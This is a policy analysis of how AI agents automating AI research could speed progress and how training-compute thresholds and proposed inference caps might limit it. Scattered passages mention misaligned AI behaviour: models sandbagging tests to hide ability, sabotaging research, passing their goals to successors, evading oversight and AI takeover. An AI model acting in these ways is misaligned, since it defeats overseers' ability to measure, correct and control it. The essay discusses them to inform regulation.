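If small experiments are enough to find new algorithms, compute is less of a bottleneck. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in half a day at peak speed.

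Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they make a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Testing such an idea doesn't require training a whole model, but it can require many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on each project's experiments. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very strict.

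The true requirements were probably higher, because Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that an idea still helped in larger models. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The sample omits closed models and post-training. But researchers under a cap would have designed smaller experiments, so some of the innovations above the cap might have appeared anyway.

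Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have excluded few past innovations could then exclude many.

Barnett's result mildly supports the case for an inference cap. If experiments can be small, labour is the scarcer input, so limiting the AI copies that supply it would slow research more than limiting the experiments.

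### Whether the gains compound

The worked example adds labour only once and leaves out the feedback loop, which Chan and colleagues model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If copies do all the research and their number rises in proportion to A, progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

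This condition is usually stated as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of labour. At r = 1.5, doubling the labour eventually makes the software 2.8 times as good, so the chips can run 2.8 times as many copies and progress speeds up. At r = 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as good and progress slows. At r = 1, progress continues at the same rate.

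Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with a loop that fades.

Chan and colleagues use the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of software quality after full automation would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

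The average λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. Models of this kind usually limit λ to at most 1, as Whitfill and Wu's does. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, and r is probably lower for a fixed stock of chips. The estimates measure efficiency in training, but the number of copies depends on efficiency in inference. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for labour, which could bias r in either direction. However, most estimates ignore progress in post-training and in the tools that agents use, so they may be too low.

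This calculation ignores experiment compute, so even an r well above 1 would not be enough for explosive growth if experiments were a bottleneck. According to Whitfill and Wu, r above 1 is enough if labour and compute are substitutes. If they are complements, explosive growth also requires proportional improvements to get easier to find as software improves. If improvements did get easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

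It also matters whether the copies make AI more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency gains as growth in the population of automated researchers. Capability gains raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but add no labour. If the population is fixed and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth cannot stay exponential.

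A cap that held the number of copies constant would create these conditions. But the result assumes that a more capable copy doesn't count as several researchers. Chan and colleagues consider the opposite assumption, that effective labour rises in proportion to capability, though they call it "potentially questionable". If it holds, progress could still accelerate under the cap.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

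All these models assume that a developer can always speed up research by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. He argues that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even if it brought in an enormous number of engineers, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

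AI experiments have the same problem, since they include computations that must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily make any single experiment finish sooner. Suppose a project takes 30 days, with 20 spent on thinking and coding and 10 on a training run. Even if unlimited copies reduced the 20 days to nothing, the project would still take 10 days, making it only three times as fast.

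The need to coordinate copies also limits how many a developer can use productively at once. Copies of one model share the same biases, which makes extra copies less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better coordination tools raise the limit, and Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and context much more easily than people can, so he thinks the switch from human to automated research could bring a large one-off gain. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in labour, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than labour grows, but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates, but by less. If they improve even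 more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied which of these is right. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The answer would help a regulator set a cap, because a limit of 100,000 copies would not constrain a developer that can usefully coordinate only 10,000.

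Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to go round once. Many models treat improvement as continuous, and for some parameter values they predict infinite capability at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He shows that if improvement comes in separate rounds, capability can only become infinite by a finite date if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

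One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers working to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. After four years the speed is infinite. If no round can take less than three months, the speed stays finite but eventually grows 16-fold a year.

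The same reasoning applies to software, because a developer that trains each model from scratch has to wait for the training run to finish. Extra copies can make the next model a bigger improvement, but they can't finish the run sooner unless they make training more efficient. They could also avoid the wait by improving an existing model without retraining it. Even with a fixed generation time, progress can be faster than exponential if the improvements grow quickly enough from one generation to the next. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger against infinite growth than against growth too fast for governments to handle.

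### Measured acceleration

The most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

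METR published its higher estimate, of about two times, on 5 November. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed researchers. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report as saying that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

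METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

These findings conflict less than they seem because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling and consistent with "at least 1.5". This calculation is rough because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so the speed-up relative to no AI at all would be larger.

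METR also had newer data, which included models that Anthropic had not yet released, and this is why its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. But METR and Anthropic do disagree to some extent. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

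METR's figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI automates more of the research, progress could accelerate further than the figure suggests. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they are less likely to have found it because they were looking for it.

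In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers than METR. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The production function predicts a large gap between individual productivity and the overall pace if labour and experiments are complements. Taken literally, 12 times the labour and 1.7 times the pace would mean a ρ of about −1.2 with a = 0.5, at the very bottom of the range Davidson gives for other industries.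 But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and employees may have become 12 times faster at only part of their work.

The doubling also doesn't show the effect of more copies alone. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and a better assistant can speed up research even if the number of copies stays the same. Training compute was also still growing, though METR did not think its growth had sped up.

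A software intelligence explosion would require "self-sustaining acceleration", as Tom Cunningham and colleagues call it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). Citing their work, Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

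## What training-compute thresholds leave out

If running more copies of a model speeds up AI research, rules about model training will miss part of what drives progress. Nearly all existing and proposed rules for the most capable models are based on training compute. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, developers can estimate it before a run begins, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and it roughly tracks the finished model's capability.

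### Existing and proposed thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

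California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply above 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text follows California's definition. Both states place extra duties on developers above a revenue cut-off, which in California is $500 million a year, according to BillTrack50.

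The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes far lower and stricter limits. One applies to post-training, meaning all training after the long first phase on general text.

| Rule | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
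| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Nearly the same, plus registration for large developers |
| MIRI's proposal | Above 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI's proposal, post-training only | Above 10²³ | Prohibition |
| MIRI's proposal | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibition |

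The enacted laws use training compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and they don't prohibit training runs of any size. The leading developers passed the European threshold some time ago. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024.

These totals leave out the computation that a finished model uses. The million H100-equivalents in the earlier worked example deliver 2 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second. They would use 10²⁵ FLOP on inference in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ in under six days.

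A developer can use that inference to let a model below a threshold think for longer, so that it performs like a larger one. It can also have a model write training data for a better successor, or take a model that has met every requirement and run any number of copies of it to do AI research. Most of the literature is about longer thinking, but the case for an inference cap depends mainly on using copies for AI research.

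### Letting a smaller model think longer

Ord (2025) gives the best-known version of this worry in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. In his example, a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute could make a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP as capable as one trained on 10²⁷. The smaller model would be below the European and American thresholds, and the larger one would be above both. OpenAI had already varied inference compute this much, since its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thinks that deep research, an OpenAI tool based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained on 10²⁶ FLOP.

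But he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. He also notes that adding more inference often stops improving performance at some point.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, tested the argument on public benchmark results. It grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

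He summarises the trade-off as 1.4 orders of magnitude, meaning that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute. But his token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so either the counts or the summary must be slightly wrong.

Ord's argument is not much weaker if each tenfold increase in training is exchanged for 14 or 25 times more inference. Ord's example exchanges 10,000 times more inference for 1,000 times more training, or about 22 times more inference for each tenfold increase. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25, the same 1,000-fold increase would need about 16,000 times more inference, and at 14 it would need less than 3,000 times more.

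Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens rather than FLOP, which probably overstates how much extra inference compute the smaller model needs, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If developers increase the number of weights with the square root of training compute, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many weights. The smaller model would then need only five to eight times as much inference compute as the larger one to get the same score.

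The stronger evidence against Ord is that the returns level off. Among the models released in each half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller model gained more on some easier benchmarks.

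A developer probably can't make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP just by giving it more inference compute, at least on hard tasks. But this limit may not be permanent.

The number of tokens at which scores peak has risen over time on several benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla also looked only at single runs, which leaves out the gains from making many attempts and keeping the best.

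Some authors would adapt the thresholds to longer thinking. Piochi's *The Inference Gap* (2026) points out that a safety test with a fixed inference budget can miss abilities that appear only when the model reasons for longer, and proposes testing models at different budgets. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference into an equivalent amount of training. By their estimate, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer used a thousand times more per request, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the model as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

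However, their rule measures inference per request. A developer that ran ten million copies, each using the normal amount, would add nothing to the total. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus don't limit the gains from running more copies either, because they show only how well a model does on one benchmark as it writes more. Once extra thinking stops helping one copy with one problem, the developer can use the remaining chips to run other copies on other problems.

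### Training data written by models

A developer can also use long thinking to train a better model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

1. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search procedure consults the network thousands of times to look ahead. This plays better than the network alone, but costs far more computation.
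3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices directly.
4. The improved network then guides a new search, and the process repeats.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero was good enough to win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. By then the network played at a professional level even without search, so training had moved much of the benefit of the extra inference into the weights.

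Ord thinks iterated distillation and amplification, which worked for Go, could greatly speed up language model progress, since each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. But much of what people want from a language model is harder to score than a game of Go, which has a clear winner. Ord also lists ways the method could fail, such as by stalling after a few rounds or needing a larger model each time. When he wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models.

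Ruiloba Portilla's evidence on this point is indirect. Developers train smaller models on more data than would make the best use of their training compute, which makes the models cheaper to run. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 if the data are averaged another way. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating training data, but it also helps developers serve customers, so neither trend shows that anyone is running the loop.

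### What counts towards the total

Whether a threshold covers this use of inference depends on which computation the developer must count. The AI Act's total is cumulative and includes compute used to improve a model before deployment. The Act specifically names synthetic data generation, in which models produce training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes directly to changes in the weights. In California, the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

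A compute threshold can miss most of the computation used in reinforcement learning if it leaves out the writing of attempts. In the earlier example, in which eight of 64 attempts passed, the model writes eight times as many tokens as it learns from, and learning takes three times as much computation per token as writing. Writing the attempts therefore accounts for 73% of the computation. If a rule counted only the learning, a developer could do 3.7 times as much of this training under the same limit.

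Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count everything they use to develop a model, including what they use to make data, train a larger "teacher" model whose answers a smaller one learns to imitate, and build versions they discard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to omit discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of the work into whatever the rules exempt. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model without including the cost of the teacher.

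The proposal's own exemptions are limited. Developers wouldn't count free resources published by others, or work that only reduces risks to society. Because the second exemption could be abused, the proposal would require an itemised report that an auditor can check.

Training-compute thresholds can leave out models that learn from a teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this method can cut the compute for a new model by up to a factor of ten. They describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never sells it, and uses it to produce a marketable model that falls below the threshold. The original text of New York's law covered some models made this way if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, but lawmakers then adopted California's definition.

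Automated research is even harder to classify. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, and call basic research that later helps a model a grey area. When people did nearly all the research, excluding their labour made little difference to a count of computation. But if AI agents do the research instead, that labour becomes inference compute. Suppose a million agents spend a month finding a better training method, which the developer uses in its next five models. A regulator could assign that computation to the first model, divide it among all five, or ignore it.

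Even the broadest count of training compute would not limit how many agents a developer runs. Under the enacted laws, a higher total only brings more models under the rules, and the leading developers' models are already above the European threshold. Under an outright prohibition such as MIRI's, a broad count would matter more, because research could use up the compute allowed for the next model. But a developer could still run as many agents as it liked on research that it didn't assign to a training run.

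### Any number of copies

Suppose a government solves both of the earlier problems. Developers count every FLOP that goes into a model, including those other models used to write its training data, and test the finished model with as much thinking time as it can use. A model passes all the tests, and its developer runs 1,000 copies on AI research in January and a million in February. The training total and test results remain correct, because the weights haven't changed and no copy thinks for longer than the tests allowed, but the automated workforce is a thousand times larger.

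A very strict training limit would not remove the problem either. Training a 16-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes just under 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within MIRI's upper limit. The chips in the worked example could run 125 million copies of it at 50 tokens a second, compared with 10 million copies of the 200-billion-parameter model. Smaller models need less compute per token, so a lower training limit can increase the number of copies the same chips can run.

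However, those copies would be less capable, which is the best defense of training limits. If no model below the limit can do useful research, it doesn't matter how many copies a developer runs. MIRI's proposal also requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a regulator could make that approval conditional on how the model is used. So the claim that training limits don't affect the automated workforce is accurate for the enacted laws but too strong for a treaty like MIRI's.

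The reply also gets weaker with time. A limit on new training doesn't remove models that developers have already trained, including those now doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Better algorithms will also raise what a developer can achieve below the limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress doubles the value of training compute for language models about every nine months. At that pace, developers would need about five years to get from 10²⁴ FLOP what they now get from 10²⁶. If a large automated workforce made algorithmic progress six times faster, as in the earlier example of complements, they would need about ten months. Without a limit on the number of copies, automated research could therefore make the training limit less effective.

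European rules come closest to dealing with this. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says the Code lists an increase in inference compute as an example of what can trigger an update. A regulator could perhaps apply that to a jump in the number of copies. But the developer judges whether a change is material, and even if it is, the developer only has to update the report and can keep adding copies. A direct limit would have to restrict the inference, the copies or the models that a developer may use for research.

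### Models that stay inside the company

Many research agents run on models that the public can't use yet. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A developer could also choose never to release its best research model, so it matters whether the law applies before a sale or release.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it "an open question" whether the EU's Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal agents, but its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, however, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models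 used inside a company, because a working agent needs tools and connections to other software.

Two exemptions point the other way, one for systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and one for research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that work on commercial models shouldn't qualify as purely scientific. The Commission's guidelines include internal use when it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the Union. An agent that keeps a chatbot running would probably meet that test, but it is less clear whether an agent inventing a training method for a model due next year would. The guidelines also don't bind the courts.

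A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will reach the European threshold. Ord's more pessimistic claim, that the threshold requires oversight only when a model goes on the market, therefore seems too strong. But Kwon and Casper note that detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due only when it goes on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the developer's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

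California and New York require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York also requires large developers to register, so its regulator knows which companies to ask about internal use.

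Kwon and Casper see several weaknesses in these rules. Regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check the summaries. The developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, so small changes can add up between reports. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do less about internal use. It would let officials request a developer's code and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody.

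California's definition of catastrophic risk also fits automated research poorly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the definition as covering mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and loss of control. Faster AI research is not on that list, although it could make the listed risks more likely. The European Code fits better because it names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

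Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long or how much a developer uses a model, or how far it relies on the results. If a regulator defined the word by amount of use, developers would have to start measuring their internal inference. Heavy use would still only require them to review the risks, and they could then keep adding copies of the model.

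## What an inference cap could limit

To stop a developer from adding copies, a rule has to limit something an inspector can count, such as chips, copies, tokens or models. The choice matters because a developer that reaches a limit on one of these can often get more research done by changing another.

### Six possible limits

Suppose the developer in the worked example uses a tenth of its million H100-equivalents to run a million research agents, each at 50 tokens a second. A regulator could try to restrict the agents with any of these rules.

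| What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|
| All inference | At most 400,000 H100-equivalents may run models, for any purpose |
| Compute for capabilities research | At most 20% of the developer's chips, or at most 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Compute left over after customers | At least 70% of the chips must serve customers |
| Copies working on AI research | At most 100,000 at a time |
| Thinking per task | At most 100,000 tokens for each research task |
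| Models that may do AI research | Only models below a set test score, or at least nine months old |

A limit on all inference is easy to state but poorly targeted, because it takes chips from customers as well as from research agents. It might not even reduce research, since the developer could turn customers away and give their chips to its agents. One recent plan would restrict training instead and leave inference unlimited. More than two dozen researchers want a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch to making chips that run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. Those chips could run any number of research agents, though the agents would have trouble training a successor on them.

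Limits on capabilities research cover training and experiments as well as agents, so the developer can't get around them by moving idle chips to experiments, as it could under a cap on copies alone. But the developer decides how to divide its allowance and could use all of it for agents.

A rule could also limit capabilities research indirectly, by setting a minimum share of chips that must serve customers. If that minimum is 70%, only 30% is left for everything else. An auditor would then have to recognise customer use, which is probably easier than recognising capabilities research. But the developer could still use the whole 30% for capabilities research.

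A limit on copies directly restricts the size of the automated workforce. A thinking budget restricts how much a copy may write before it finishes a task, to keep a developer from making up for a weaker model with longer thinking. The developer can easily get around this budget by splitting a task that needs 500,000 tokens into five tasks of 100,000 and having each copy leave notes for the next.

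A limit on which models may do research leaves the developer free to build and sell better ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would restrict the development of new models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports his November 2026 proposal that companies agree on common limits for new models and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. A developer could still run any number of copies of a model that met the limits.

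Governments could also make developers wait before releasing a model to the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same speed. A developer could use the unreleased model for its own research during the delay.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the most detailed set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. It wrote the post in about a week, in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and calls the proposals tentative. The proposals assume that the US government acts alone.

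The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which the government would forbid any improvement in the capabilities of leading models, including internal ones. It could enforce this by requiring developers to use their compute only to serve customers and leave any surplus chips idle. Research agents, experiments and training runs would stop, including those for safety. People could still find ways to make existing models cheaper to run, and a developer that expected the pause could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards.

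A second option would let research continue on a small share of the chips. For example, developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research or donations to outside safety organisations. The remaining 5% would have to cover training, experiments and research agents. In the worked example, 5% is 50,000 H100-equivalents, which could run 500,000 copies if the developer did no training or experiments.

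The project makes the safety share conditional on publication because it doubts that regulators can tell safety research from capabilities research, and thinks most work mixes the two. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. But companies would hesitate to use their best code and algorithms in experiments they had to publish, so the safety work could become less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore allow some secrets, such as a model's architecture, and start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Its forecasts assume that the full 25% would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which makes the effective allowance for capabilities research 10%.

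A developer could also exploit the customer share by selling inference to an outside firm, having that firm generate and grade training data, and buying the data back. The project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything customers produce.

A third option restricts which models may do AI research. The project's best guess at such a rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist this research. In November 2026, the rule would have limited researchers to models from February or earlier. In February, by Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research. The rule would not limit the number of copies.

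The project expects several benefits from this rule. Developers now use their best models internally before releasing them. The rule would reverse that order, so the public would see a model's abilities before the model could work on its successors. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of training the next model to serve its own goals, would get the chance later. If progress were slow, the rule would have little effect, since a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly might therefore accept the rule.

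Instead of the age rule, the government could set a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project thinks the US alone could hold this ceiling constant only if it was fairly high. A date is also simpler to check than a score, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

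The last option is a ceiling on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to a permanent AI takeover or a similar catastrophe. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit such as 1% per month.

The project derives its 1% threshold from made-up numbers. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of takeover, and that regulation might reduce that chance to 40%. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk does reach about 40% after 18 months. But that timeline assumes no regulation. If the ceiling stretched it to two and a half years, the monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6%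 to keep the total at 40%. The project itself calls its threshold enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Why the options come in that order

The options run from the easiest to enforce to the one that would work best if done well. A pause needs hardly any preparation, so the project treats it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Minimum shares require auditors who can check where the compute goes. The age rule requires auditors to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The risk ceiling requires competent assessors whose numbers the government will act on, and few such people exist. The project recommends introducing the options roughly in this order, but choosing only one of minimum shares and the age rule, and skipping the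 pause if dangerous capabilities still seem far away.

The project prefers the risk ceiling in principle because a fixed share of compute provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. It makes the same criticism of the age rule, though less strongly, because it expects that rule to allow faster progress than minimum shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

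A risk ceiling also rewards precautions unrelated to speed. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to pass its own goals on to a successor. The company could keep using that model for research under a compute limit, as long as it stayed within its allowance. Under a risk ceiling, the assessors' estimate would rise, giving the company a strong reason to withdraw the model. The company could also make room under the ceiling for further progress by choosing algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient.

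But nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate is biased. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could press for high ones against a company it disliked. Minimum shares treat every company alike, and a breach is easier to recognise. It would be hard to call the risk ceiling the best option if one doesn't trust the government.

Any of these rules could take effect only once a set condition is met. The project's members are confident that strong limits make sense once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagree about whether to impose them sooner. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes devoting 25% of compute to safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. IFP, an American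 think tank, proposes that once automated research passes a threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute and staff to customers, new applications or safety. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies this, and its version of pacing could still allow much faster progress than today's.

### Faster, cheaper and stronger copies

Chan and colleagues expect each generation of models to make the automated workforce larger, smarter and faster, so a cap has to keep working as the models change. The table shows how four changes affect each limit. "Holds" means the change doesn't let the developer do more research within the limit.

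| Limit | Every copy runs ten times faster | The model costs a tenth as much to run | One strong model replaces many weak ones | The developer buys more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inference, fixed amount | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Research compute, fixed amount | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Research compute, fixed share | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum share for customers | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
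| Number of copies | Fails | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| Tokens per task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
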